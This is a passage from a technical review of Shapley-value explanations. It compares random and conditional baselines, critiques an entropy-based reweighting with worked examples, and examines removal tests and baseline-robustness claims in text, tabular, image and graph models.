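We can try this on the two comparisons for "plot". With "script" as the replacement, the contribution turns positive once Ĥ is below 0.867, which only requires the model to be more than about 71% sure of the label from "script" alone. With "practice", Ĥ would have to be below 0.067, which requires more than 99% certainty, so the correction would probably shrink the −0.48 without making it positive.

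Rearranging the formula makes its side effects clearer:

f1 − Ĥf2 = (f1 − f2) + (1 − Ĥ)f2

The first bracket is the ordinary contribution. The remaining term can't be negative, because f2 is a probability and Ĥ is at most 1. The reweighting therefore never lowers a word's credit and nearly always raises it, whether or not the model uses the word.

Suppose the model ignores a word, so that f1 = f2 = 0.8, and the replacement has Ĥ = 0.6. The word gets 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, but the dummy property requires 0. Efficiency fails as well. If a model returns 0.8 for every input, the attributions for a five-word review should add up to 0. With Ĥ = 0.6 throughout, each word gets 0.32 and the total is 1.6, which is larger than any probability.

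The correction can also make a word count in favour of both labels. With two labels, ordinary Shapley values for one label are the negatives of those for the other, because the two probabilities add up to 1. For the ignored word above, f1 = f2 = 0.2 for "positive", so its corrected value for that label is 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08. Its corrected value for "negative" is 0.32, so both values are positive although the word affects neither label.

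There is a further problem with using entropy to correct a directional bias, since entropy has no direction. A replacement that is 95% likely to go with y has the same Ĥ as one that is 95% likely to go against it. Suppose that f1 = 0.6 and that a truly neutral replacement would give f2 = 0.5, so the right answer is 0.1. The baseline draws one replacement of each kind:

| Replacement | f2 | Ordinary contribution | Reweighted contribution |
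|---|---|---|---|
| Leans 95/5 towards y | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.34 |
| Leans 95/5 away from y | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 |

Before reweighting, the errors cancel, so the average is correct. In the first row, reweighting corrects the sign but overshoots. In the second row, f2 is already too low, and reweighting lowers it further. The reweighted average is more than four times the right answer.

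Another option is to weight the whole difference, adding Ĥ(f1 − f2) at each step and dividing the total by the sum of the weights. A word the model ignores would then get zero, and the two replacements in the table would average to 0.1. This would still discount one-sided replacements, as the correction was meant to do, but efficiency could still fail because different steps would have different weights.

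### Two controls that would isolate the effect of entropy

Lu reports that the reweighting improves removal-test scores for both baselines. These tests use only the ranking of the words, so losing efficiency doesn't affect them directly. It is still unclear whether the improvement comes from entropy or from some other way the formula changes the ranking.

A constant-weight control would multiply f2 by the same number c every time, for instance the average of the real weights. This uses no information about the replacement, but it can still change the ranking. The difference between two words' Shapley values is a weighted sum of v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ {j}) over sets R of other words. If R contains r of the n words, a constant weight multiplies its term by

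[ (n − r − 1) + c(r + 1) ] / n

For a 20-word review with c = 0.6, this factor is 0.98 when none of the other words is present and 0.62 when all 18 are. The constant weight therefore makes comparisons count more when few other words are present. This shift may matter on its own, since WeightedSHAP, an existing method that Lu cites, adjusts how much each marginal contribution counts in order to bring out influential features. If a constant weight scored as well as Ĥ, uninformative replacements would not be needed to explain the improvement.

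A shuffled-weight control would assign the real weights to replacements at random. This would keep the spread of weights but remove their link to particular replacements. If the scores fell to those obtained with the constant weight, that would be good evidence that the entropy of each replacement matters.

It would be worth shuffling the weights both across the whole review and among the draws for a single word. The conditional baseline tends to replace an adjective such as "bright" with other adjectives, many of which have a clear sentiment and so a low Ĥ, and to replace "a" with other function words, which have a high Ĥ. The extra term (1 − Ĥ)f2 would then favour words in places where opinions usually appear, even when the model ignores those words. Shuffling among a word's draws would keep this advantage, while shuffling across the review would remove it. The preprint reports neither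 a constant-weight control nor a shuffled one.

### How far the diagnosis reaches

Lu's explanation of the "plot" example is sound even without the asymmetric-interaction formula or the entropy weight. A replacement can carry information about the label, and the original word's attribution then depends on how both words shift the model's prediction. Work by Pham and colleagues on predictable words and by Sridhar and colleagues on masked images makes it more plausible that replacements cause problems beyond this review.

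The mechanism isn't a reason to prefer the random baseline over the conditional one. For the positive review "most new movies have a bright sheen", Lu shows that a random draw can produce "most new movies have an extraordinary bore". Lu uses this sentence to argue that random draws can read like real reviews, but "bore" is also strongly negative. Comparing the two baselines would require measuring how positive or negative their replacements are across many reviews, which Lu doesn't do.

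Those measurements would score only one kind of error. A perfectly neutral replacement can still create an off-distribution input, and neutrality doesn't determine whether an unused feature should get credit. The diagnosis is most useful for checking individual explanations. If a word's attribution looks strange, an analyst can list the replacements behind it, with f1 and f2 for each, and see whether a few one-sided words account for most of the result.

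## Experiments where the right answer is known

Lu had to infer the correct ranking for "plot is fun but confusing" from tests on the model. Other researchers design experiments where they know the right answer in advance, either by choosing which features cause the outcome or by drawing the features from a distribution simple enough to give exact attributions. They can then measure how far an explanation is off.

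### Loans: a test the random baseline was certain to win

The clearest example of two baselines changing rank is a pair of experiments by Chen and colleagues. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict who would default, using features such as age, number of open bank accounts and amount requested. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set the top feature to its average, then the second, and so on up to ten. A good ranking should quickly reduce the predicted log odds of default, which a logistic regression computes as a weighted sum of the features. Rankings from the random baseline reduced the log odds far more than rankings from the conditional baseline.

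This follows from the algebra. Setting feature i to its average lowers the log odds by β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the feature's attribution under the random baseline. Ranking features by that number picks the largest available reduction at every step, so no other ranking can lower the log odds more after any number of changes. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation.

The conditional baseline can do worse than the random baseline when an applicant uses attributions to choose which feature to change first. Suppose the log odds equal x1, the model ignores a second feature x2, and both features average 0 with a correlation of 0.8. For an applicant at (0.5, 1.5), the conditional attributions are −0.1 for x1 and 0.6 for x2. The applicant would change x2 first, which leaves the log odds unchanged. The random attributions are 0.5 and 0, so the applicant would change x1 first and get the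 whole reduction in log odds.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which baseline is better in general, but it does show that the difference is large on real loan data, which the algebra alone can't establish. It is also a fair test for someone who wants to know which entries on the form raised the score. But which baseline scores best depends on the replacement value. If applicants instead move their features to those of a typical approved borrower r, the reduction in log odds is β_i(x_i − r_i), and a fixed reference at r is certain to score best. With both coefficients at 1, averages of 0, an applicant at (2, 1.5) and an approved borrower at (1, −1), the random baseline ranks the first feature highest, even though changing it lowers the log odds by 1 and changing the second lowers them by 2.5.

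### Genes: a result that depends on the model

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus random noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. They counted how many of the 40 causal genes appeared by each point in the ranking. A random order would place about 4 in the first 100. Both baselines did better than that, and the conditional baseline found more causal genes than the random baseline.

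In this experiment, either baseline could rank the causal genes better, depending on which genes the Lasso keeps. When several genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. Suppose it keeps a harmless gene and drops a causal one that has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The random baseline gives the causal gene zero, which ties it with every other gene the model dropped. If both genes are normally distributed and the kept gene has a coefficient of 1, the conditional baseline gives the harmless gene an average score of 0.58 and the causal gene 0.32, which moves the causal gene well up the ranking. But if the Lasso keeps the causal gene instead, the harmless one gets the 0.32 and may outrank another causal gene with a smaller coefficient. Spreading credit across correlated genes helped on balance in this dataset, but it could hurt in another.

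Chen and colleagues then kept the random baseline but replaced the Lasso with Elastic Net, the faster alternative mentioned earlier, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients so that correlated features share weight. Elastic Net recovered more causal genes than the Lasso did. Chen and colleagues don't report results for Elastic Net with the conditional baseline, so we can't tell whether spreading credit through both the model and the baseline would help further or make the ranking less clear. The experiment supports using the conditional baseline for discovery when the model has dropped features that matter, but not in general.

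The choice of which orders to include in the Shapley average can matter as much as the model. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) study cancer prognosis, where genes may act partly through disease stage. They keep the conditional baseline but count only the orders that reveal genes before disease stage. With genes G, disease stage D and a confounder C, that leaves GDC, GCD and CGD. In a small simulation, this change alone took the genes from half as important as disease stage to twice as important. An analyst comparing two published gene rankings could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the baseline.

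### Body mass index in a model that leaves it out

Chen and colleagues' mortality study has a different kind of known answer, which is the list of features in the model. They used US health survey data from 1999 to 2014 to predict death within five years. The linear model uses age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index, so the random baseline gives body mass index an attribution of zero. The conditional baseline gives it a nonzero attribution, and including it in the explanation reduces the relative importance of the other features. Two analysts explaining the same model could report different conditional attributions for waist circumference because only one included body mass index.

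This credit can alert an auditor to stand-ins for a missing feature, as with sex in the fairness audits discussed earlier, but it doesn't prove that the model used the feature itself. It also misleads a patient who takes it as advice, because changing the body mass index on her record wouldn't change the prediction. The decomposition by Michiels and colleagues would show this, since a feature that the model ignores always has a direct part of zero.

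Auditors can also leave the protected characteristic out of the explanation. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test by Mougan and colleagues. The auditor computes attributions for the model's features, then trains a second model to predict each person's group from those attributions. If the second model beats chance, Ferrara concludes that the first treats the groups differently. That conclusion needs the same care as interpreting credit given to an unused feature. In a linear model that uses only income, the random-baseline attribution is the coefficient times the difference between a person's income and the average. The second model will therefore beat chance whenever the groups have different incomes, even if the lender has a good reason to use income.

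The random baseline's zero is also an incomplete answer for an auditor, because explanations that rely on off-distribution inputs can misrepresent how a model behaves on real data (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*).

### The wrong baseline and a bad estimate

An attribution can miss its target because the analyst chose the wrong baseline, or because the analyst chose the right one and estimated it badly. The total error is the sum of two parts:

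error = (exact value under the chosen baseline − target) + (estimate − exact value)

Take f = x1 at the input (1,1), with a correlation of 0.8 between x1 and x2. If we want the conditional attribution of x2, the right answer is 0.4. The random baseline gives 0, and more data won't reduce that error. An analyst who uses the conditional baseline but estimates the correlation as 0.6 gets 0.3, and more data would help correct the estimate. If we want the random-baseline attribution instead, the right answer is 0, and even an exact conditional calculation is off by 0.4.

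Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, measured these errors against the exact conditional attribution. They simulated three or ten features from several distributions, fitted models to 2,000 rows at a time and explained 1,000 test cases in total. In their simplest setting, the outcome was the sum of three normally distributed features plus a little noise. The random baseline worked well when the features were independent, but every conditional estimate had smaller errors once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

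We can calculate how much of the error in that setting comes from the baseline. For f = x1 + x2 + x3, the average gap between the exact random and conditional attributions is 0.05 at a correlation of 0.05, 0.31 at 0.5, 0.23 at 0.9 and 0.11 at 0.98. The gap shrinks at high correlations because nearly identical features with equal coefficients get nearly equal credit under both baselines. For a model that uses only one of two correlated features, the gap keeps growing and reaches about 0.39 at a correlation of 0.98. So an analyst can't tell from a strong correlation alone how far the random baseline is from the conditional one.

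A harder test by Aas and colleagues used ten features with skewed, heavy-tailed distributions and a model built from decision trees. The average errors were:

| Method | Error against exact conditional values |
|---|---|
| Random baseline | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar training rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows, then copula | 0.236 |
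| Similar rows, then normal distribution | 0.199 |

The "similar rows" method weights each training row by how closely it matches the present features. This works when few features are present, but close matches become rare as more are added. The best method therefore uses similar rows for up to three present features and a normal distribution for more. Its error was about one sixth of the random baseline's, even though the data weren't normal.

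The similar-rows method also makes the two kinds of error hard to separate. Strict matching leaves few rows and a noisy estimate, while loose matching includes people who don't match. If matching is so loose that every row counts equally, the method becomes the random baseline. A paper can therefore report "conditional" attributions that are close to those from the random baseline because its matching was too loose.

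Aas and colleagues also explained a mortgage-default model with 28 features drawn from customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk most under their preferred conditional estimate and lowered it most under the random baseline. They trust the conditional result because of their simulations, but nobody knows the true conditional values for these customers.

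### How accuracy changes with correlation and data

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares many more ways of estimating the conditional baseline. The study simulates eight normally distributed features and sets the correlation between neighbouring features to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. It fits models to 1,000 rows and explains 250 cases, again with exact conditional values as the target.

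When the features were uncorrelated, the random baseline was among the most accurate methods, as expected, because the two targets then coincide. When they were correlated, methods that assumed a normal distribution generally did best, as expected, because the data were drawn from one. Methods that learn to generate realistic feature values came next at low and moderate correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, it was often better to fit a separate regression for each coalition, predicting the model's output from the present features alone. When Olsen and colleagues switched to skewed features, assuming a normal distribution worked less well. With only 100 training rows, the random baseline improved relative to the others because it has no conditional distribution to learn.

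On real datasets, the exact attributions are unknown. Olsen and colleagues instead used Frye and colleagues' squared-error score. Because the exact conditional baseline minimises that score, the comparison can't tell us whether conditional attributions are the right goal. It can show how much a poor estimate loses:

| Dataset | Random baseline | Best conditional estimate | Worst conditional estimate |
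|---|---|---|---|
| Age of abalone (shellfish), seven features | 8.68 | 1.17 | 5.64 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.168 |
| Red wine quality | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.202 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.085 |

On the wine and income data, the worst conditional estimate scored worse than the random baseline, even though the score favours the conditional target. The worst method on the income data was a neural network of the kind Frye and colleagues proposed, and the worst on the wine data assumed a distribution that fitted the data badly. An analyst who picks the conditional baseline for good reasons can therefore end up further from the conditional target than one who ignores the correlations.

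### What better estimates cost

On the income data, the more accurate methods needed more processor time. Explaining 162 people took about 71 minutes with the random baseline. Fitting a fairly simple regression for each coalition took under three hours and reduced the score from 0.041 to 0.033. The best method, which fitted boosted decision trees for each coalition, reached 0.026 but took more than 35 days.

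The random baseline isn't always much faster, though. In one of the eight-feature simulations, it took about 36 minutes to explain 250 cases, and the normal-distribution method took 37. Both called a slow model nearly 16 million times. Flexible regressions for each coalition took 100 seconds, almost all of it for training. Explaining all 250 cases took them only about half a second. A bank that explains thousands of decisions a day might accept a long training period for that speed.

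Newer models may reduce training time. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes the training rows as context and makes predictions without further training, so it can handle each coalition in turn. On the hardest eight-feature design, it beat the generative methods at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, but methods that assumed the correct normal distribution were more accurate. Across the simulated and real datasets, it was the best method in most cases and only slightly worse than the best in the rest, with a fraction of the running time.

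Sampling feature orders instead of using all of them adds another error. Chen and colleagues measured this error for f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 and found that the conditional estimates converged more slowly as the correlations rose. The random baseline has no such error in a linear model.

### Simulations with more than one right answer

Simulations can show how a feature's true importance depends on the baseline. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) measures importance across a whole dataset and runs a conditional and a random-baseline estimator on the same data. The model doesn't use one feature, x2, which is correlated with x1. The true importance of x2 is 1.28 under the conditional baseline and exactly 0 under the random one.

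The model f = 2x1, with standard normal features x1 and x2 correlated at 0.8, has an output variance of 4. Knowing x2 alone explains 64% of that variance, or 2.56, while learning x2 after x1 explains nothing more. Averaging the two orders gives x2 a Shapley value of 1.28. The random baseline breaks the correlation between the features, so x2 explains nothing in either order and its value is 0. An estimate of 1.28 is therefore correct only if the Shapley value is meant to account for the correlation.

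*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) extends the idea to four targets, called structural, marginal, conditional and Shapley importance, for up to 50 features. Conditional importance is what a feature adds once the others are known, which is different from using a conditional baseline. A proxy, which only correlates with a feature that matters, has zero conditional importance. It can still have positive Shapley importance, because it is informative in coalitions that lack the feature it stands in for. When the outcome depends only on interactions between features, every feature has zero marginal importance.

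## Removal tests on text and image models

For most text and image models, nobody knows the correct attributions in advance, so researchers tend to score explanations with removal tests, like the one Chen and colleagues ran on loan applications. In these tests, researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, or keep only those features, and measure how the prediction changes. If the ranking is good, removing its top features should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those features should nearly preserve it.

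### Three scores from two edited texts

Lu uses three scores of this kind. Each compares f(x), the model's probability for the label it predicted, with its probability for the same label after an edit to the text. The edit depends on which words are in the top k% of the explanation's ranking.

- Log-odds: the logarithm of the probability without the top words divided by f(x). Lower is better. (Despite the name, the formula compares probabilities, not odds.)
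- Comprehensiveness: f(x) minus the probability without the top words. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency: f(x) minus the probability with only the top words. Lower is better.

Suppose a model gives "plot is fun but confusing" a 0.9 probability of being negative. With k = 20, the top words of a five-word review are a single word. One explanation ranks "confusing" first and another ranks "plot" first. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, they score as follows:

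| Top word | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| confusing | 0.30 | 0.95 | −1.10 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| plot | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The first explanation scores best on all three measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the model gives the label a higher probability from "confusing" alone than from the whole review, which also contains "fun".

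Log-odds and comprehensiveness use the same edited text, so they are not independent evidence. On a single text, they always rank explanations the same way. Their averages over several texts can rank explanations differently, because the logarithm gives a lot of weight to very small probabilities. For example, if two texts both start at a probability of 1, an explanation that lowers both to 0.4 scores 0.60 on comprehensiveness and −0.92 on log-odds. One that lowers them to 0.9 and 0.01 scores 0.545 and −2.36, which is worse on comprehensiveness but much better on log-odds.

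### Random against conditional on five datasets

Lu ran these tests on five text datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Texts explained | Average words | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a film review | 2 | 1,000 | 19 | 90.5% |
| Yelp-2 | Sentiment of a business review | 2 | 200 | 32 | 96.2% |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 1,000 | 21 | 89.4% |
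| SNIPS | Purpose of a voice command | 7 | 700 | 9 | 97.7% |
| 20Newsgroup | Topic of a forum post | 20 | 300 | 143 | 74.5% |

The models were BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT trained differently. To remove a word, Lu either deleted it or replaced it with padding, the filler normally used to bring short texts to a common length. In the main experiments, Lu used 1,000 samples to estimate the value function and set k between 10 and 50 to limit how strange the edited texts became.

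With BERT, the random baseline beat the conditional one on SST-2, SNLI and Yelp-2. Uncertainty reweighting improved both baselines on every dataset, and the reweighted random baseline did best overall. Lu also reports that the conditional baseline can outperform the random one on SNIPS and 20Newsgroup, but only the conditional baseline was reweighted in that comparison.

A smaller repeat allows a like-for-like comparison. It used BERT with k = 20, 100 samples and five runs:

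| Dataset | Baseline | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Random | −2.63 | 0.388 | 0.002 |
| | Conditional | −2.26 | 0.352 | 0.027 |
| | Random, reweighted | −3.92 | 0.553 | −0.009 |
| | Conditional, reweighted | −3.19 | 0.464 | 0.001 |
| SNIPS | Random | −1.19 | 0.244 | 0.003 |
| | Conditional | −1.13 | 0.232 | 0.006 |
| | Random, reweighted | −1.70 | 0.332 | −0.002 |
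| | Conditional, reweighted | −1.58 | 0.310 | 0.001 |
| 20Newsgroup | Random | −2.50 | 0.471 | −0.026 |
| | Conditional | −2.70 | 0.530 | −0.019 |
| | Random, reweighted | −4.10 | 0.701 | −0.057 |
| | Conditional, reweighted | −3.25 | 0.595 | −0.036 |

Without reweighting, the random baseline does better than the conditional baseline on log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency for both SST-2 and SNIPS, though only narrowly on SNIPS. On 20Newsgroup, the conditional baseline does better on log-odds and comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

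On 20Newsgroup, the conditional baseline beats the random one by 0.20 in log-odds. The reported uncertainties are 0.10 for the conditional baseline and 0.06 for the random one, so the difference is probably real. The sufficiency gap is 0.007, with uncertainties of 0.005 and 0.008, and could easily be noise. These uncertainties presumably describe the spread over the five runs. If so, they don't account for how much the scores would change with a different set of 300 posts.

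The effect also varies a lot between texts, which the averages don't show. On SST-2, a log-odds score of −2.63 corresponds to a typical fall to about 7% of the original probability. If every review's probability had fallen that far from near 1, comprehensiveness would be about 0.93, but it is 0.39. The probability must have fallen to a tiny value for a minority of reviews and barely changed for many others.

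Reweighting made a bigger difference than the choice of baseline. On SST-2, it changed the random baseline's log-odds by 1.29, while the two uncorrected baselines differed by 0.37. On 20Newsgroup, it reversed the order of the two baselines. Without the constant-weight and shuffled-weight controls described earlier, these gains can't be attributed to neutral replacements.

Lu also trained BERT further on the five datasets to make its conditional replacements more like their texts. This variant did significantly better than the ordinary conditional baseline on every dataset at k = 20, though its replacements were still imperfect. One example reads "most new movies have gone the back". The improvement suggests that some of the conditional baseline's losses came from a poor estimate of the conditional distribution, a problem that Olsen and colleagues also saw on tabular data. The comparison with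 the random baseline therefore reflects both the choice of target and the quality of the word generator.

With RoBERTa, padding and deletion gave identical results. Lu suggests that RoBERTa's training may have made it more robust to changes in the input. A likelier explanation is that common software skips padding when it assigns word positions for RoBERTa. If the model's attention also ignores the padding, both edits produce the same input, and the identical results would not be evidence of robustness.

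### Agreement with GPT-4 and one annotator

Lu also asked GPT-4 and one NLP researcher to rank the words of between 74 and 86 texts per model and dataset. Their rankings agreed well, with average rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86, but neither agreed much with the Shapley rankings. Across both models, two datasets and four versions of the baselines, all 32 average correlations with the Shapley rankings lie between −0.001 and 0.231.

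For BERT on SST-2, reweighting raised the correlation with the annotator from 0.097 to 0.229 for the random baseline and from 0.115 to 0.182 for the conditional one. On SNIPS, it lowered the conditional baseline's correlation from 0.165 to 0.095, even though it improved all three removal scores. Small differences mean little, because two unrelated rankings of nine words typically have a correlation of about 0.35, positive or negative, and averaging over 86 commands still leaves an uncertainty of about 0.04.

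Lu gave GPT-4 the text and the label and asked it to rank the words based on its own understanding. Its ranking describes which words a reader would find important, but a classifier can reach the same label from other cues. A low correlation with that ranking could mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly describes a model that doesn't read as people do. The removal tests, which have a problem of their own, are somewhat consistent with the second possibility, because the rankings from GPT-4 and the annotator scored no better on them than the Shapley rankings did.

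### A removal test has a baseline too

A removal test has to replace the words it removes, just as the Shapley calculation does. If v is the test's own value function, comprehensiveness is f(x) − v(all words except the top ones), and sufficiency is f(x) − v(top words only). When the replacement is padding, v is the value function of a fixed padding baseline, so the test measures which words matter relative to padding, whichever baseline the explanation used.

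The loan experiment has already shown how this can decide the winner in advance. The same reversal can happen between the random and conditional baselines, if the test changes from average values to conditional draws. Take the earlier applicant at (0.5, 1.5), whose log odds equal x1 and for whom both features average 0. The random baseline ranked x1 first, and the conditional baseline ranked the unused x2 first. If we apply the same subtractions to the log odds, removing or keeping one feature gives these scores:

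| Test fills the gap with | Feature ranked first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | x1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Averages | x2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional draws | x1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Conditional draws | x2 | 0 | −0.7 |

The model is the same in both halves of the table. Each baseline scores best on both measures when the test fills in removed features the same way the baseline does. With conditional draws, removing x1 raises the expected log odds from 0.5 to 1.2, because x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, so x2 = 1.5 implies a high x1.

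Lu's tests are less biased toward one baseline, because neither the random nor the conditional baseline uses padding. They give a usable answer to which words would change the prediction most if blanked out. A fixed padding baseline would be the obvious candidate for that question, but Lu didn't test it. It wouldn't be certain to score best, since Shapley values average over all coalitions and the scores use only two.

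For short texts, we could find the highest possible comprehensiveness score by trying every option. With k = 20, a nine-word SNIPS command loses about two words, and there are only 36 pairs to try. The pair whose removal lowers the probability most would give the maximum score, without any Shapley calculation. Comparing each explanation's score with that maximum would show how much it could improve, though only when padding replaces the removed words.

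Retraining the model doesn't remove the circularity either. An analyst could retrain the classifier on texts with padding in random places, so that the edited texts resemble its training data. But the scores would then describe the retrained classifier, which may rely on different words than the original did.

### Eleven ways to hide part of a photograph

The most direct evidence on how much the fill-in matters comes from images. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) generated more than 20,000 explanations for two models that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection, the convolutional network ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches. They compared more than 15 attribution methods and did not specifically study Shapley baselines, but the tests they examined work much like the text scores.

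The Deletion score replaces an image's pixels step by step, starting with the most important, and adds up the model's output for the predicted class at each step, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restores the most important original pixels first, so a higher score is better. Deletion is close to comprehensiveness taken over every possible k, and Insertion is close to sufficiency.

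Picard and colleagues used 11 fill-ins for ResNet50 and 9 for the vision transformer. The 11 were:

- single colours: zero, the dataset's average or median colour, the image's own average colour, or a random colour;
- noise drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- two fill-ins that scramble the image's frequency components, one changing their strengths and the other their phases.

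On both models, the Deletion rankings of the attribution methods changed so much between fill-ins that Picard and colleagues consider the score unreliable for comparing methods. A researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable fill-in.

Insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet50 and slightly unstable on the vision transformer. However, about 80% of the Insertion score came from edited images whose internal representations in the model were far from their nearest neighbour in the training data. Insertion starts with an image that contains none of the photograph, so it favours methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data. Most of the Deletion score came from images that were still fairly close to the training data. Insertion, the more stable score, therefore depended more than Deletion on how the model handles unusual inputs.

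Picard and colleagues also tested a fix that other researchers had proposed, a combined score that subtracts Deletion from Insertion, but its rankings still depended on the fill-in. They think the earlier tests looked stable because none of the fill-ins removed much information. The same caution applies to Lu's finding that padding and deletion gave similar results with BERT. Both edits leave the model with fewer words, so we can't infer from their agreement what would happen with, for example, random replacement words.

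### The problem already exists in a linear model

Picard and colleagues prove that the fill-in can change which pixel ranking is best, even for a weighted sum of pixels. If zero replaces a removed pixel, the best Deletion score comes from ranking pixels by weight times value, as Integrated Gradients and several other methods do. They conclude that if random noise between 0 and 1 is added to the pixel instead, the best ranking is by weight alone, largest first.

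That second result has the sign backwards. Take f = 2x1 + x2 at the input (3,1), where the output is 7:

| Edit | Outputs if x1 goes first | Outputs if x2 goes first | Better order for Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | 1, then 0 | 6, then 0 | x1 first |
| Add noise (average ½) | 8, then 8.5 | 7.5, then 8.5 | x2 first |

The noise is never negative, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. To keep the outputs low, we should begin with the smallest weight, and the order that Picard and colleagues call optimal is the worst. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order changes with the fill-in. If the noise replaced the pixel's value instead of being added to it, the best order on average would be by weight times (value − ½), which is the attribution for a fixed reference of ½.

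### A fill-in built for each model

Picard and colleagues want a fill-in that removes information and keeps the edited image similar to the images the model was trained on. None of the existing fill-ins did both. Those that lowered the model's outputs more also made the images less like the training images. Some didn't remove the information, since ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to images made entirely of fill-in.

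A generative model can produce more natural replacements, and is the image counterpart of the conditional baseline. Picard and colleagues argue against it with the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generator puts it back because the rest of the image still suggests a snowy scene. The output hardly changes, so an explanation that correctly ranked the snow first gets a poor score. Pham and colleagues saw the same thing with predictable words such as "stepping". In another example, a mask of random pixels and a mask with a clear structure led to almost the same reconstructed image, so the explanations behind them would get similar scores. This is a strong objection if the question is which pixels the classifier used, but the conditional result is correct for someone who wants to know which information the rest of the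 picture doesn't supply.

Their remedy is to build the fill-in from the classifier itself:

1. Start with an image whose frequency components have the average strengths found in the dataset, which keeps it roughly natural-looking.
2. Adjust the phases of those components until the input to the classifier's last layer is as close to zero as possible.
3. During the test, replace removed pixels with the matching part of this image.

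If the input to the last layer is exactly zero, the output depends only on that layer's constant terms, so the image as a whole provides no evidence for any class. The resulting images look very different across classifiers, which Picard and colleagues take as a sign that no single image is empty for every model. In their tests, the new fill-in removed information more efficiently than existing ones and stayed closer to the training distribution.

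An improvement on those two criteria doesn't show that the new test ranks explanations correctly. Showing that would require a model whose correct explanations are already known. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image. An image that is neutral as a whole may not be neutral when part of it is placed in a real photograph, as can happen with a neutral word in a sentence. And because each classifier gets its own fill-in, a difference in scores between two classifiers could come from the fill-ins.

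### Two things called robustness

Some papers report that their explanations are robust to the choice of baseline. This usually means that an algorithm approximates the Shapley values about equally well under each baseline. The Shapley values themselves may still differ from one baseline to another.

The moving-company example shows the difference between the two. With the reference (0,0), the exact attributions are (0.5, 0.5), and with (1,0) they are (0, 1). A perfect algorithm would reproduce both, so its cosine similarity (a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction) with the exact attributions would be 1 each time. But the cosine similarity between the two sets of attributions is only 0.71.

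Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, test the first kind of robustness. Their method explains models of graphs, such as molecules made of linked atoms. It queries the model on some of the coalitions, fits a compact approximation of the value function, and calculates Shapley values from that. They tried three fixed baselines on small molecules, 30 for each, and calculated the exact values for each baseline by going through every coalition:

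| Features of absent atoms | Similarity to exact values for the same baseline | Spread of coalition values |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.997 | 0.20 |
| All zeros | 0.976 | 0.24 |
| All ones | 0.998 | 6.45 |

The middle column measures how closely Heidari and Rabusseau's approximation matches the exact Shapley values for the same baseline. They conclude from it that Shapley values are robust to the baseline, but they don't compare the exact values for one baseline with those for another. The last column suggests that these would differ greatly, since the model's output varied about 30 times as much between coalitions when the baseline was all ones as when it was the average. They also compared replacing an atom's features with deleting the atom from the molecule, and again measured each version only against its own exact values, with similarities of 0.9999 and 0.989.

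In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) train a network to quickly produce attributions for neural operators, which are networks that predict physical processes such as fluid flow. For water moving through porous ground, they compared a baseline of zero with the average of each sample, training a separate explainer for each baseline. On a grid of 64 cells, the correlation with reference values was 0.993 for zero and 0.974 for the average. Stiller and colleagues say the choice of baseline made no meaningful difference to how faithfully the attributions reproduced the model's output.

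For one sample, however, they compared the two attribution maps and found "grave differences". The maps differ because the input is the ground's permeability, so a cell set to zero blocks the flow completely, while a cell set to the average lets water through as usual. They warn readers that maps from different baselines may be uncorrelated and advise authors to report the baseline with every attribution.

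To show that the choice of baseline doesn't matter, a paper would have to compare the exact attributions between baselines, case by case.

### From BERT to large language models

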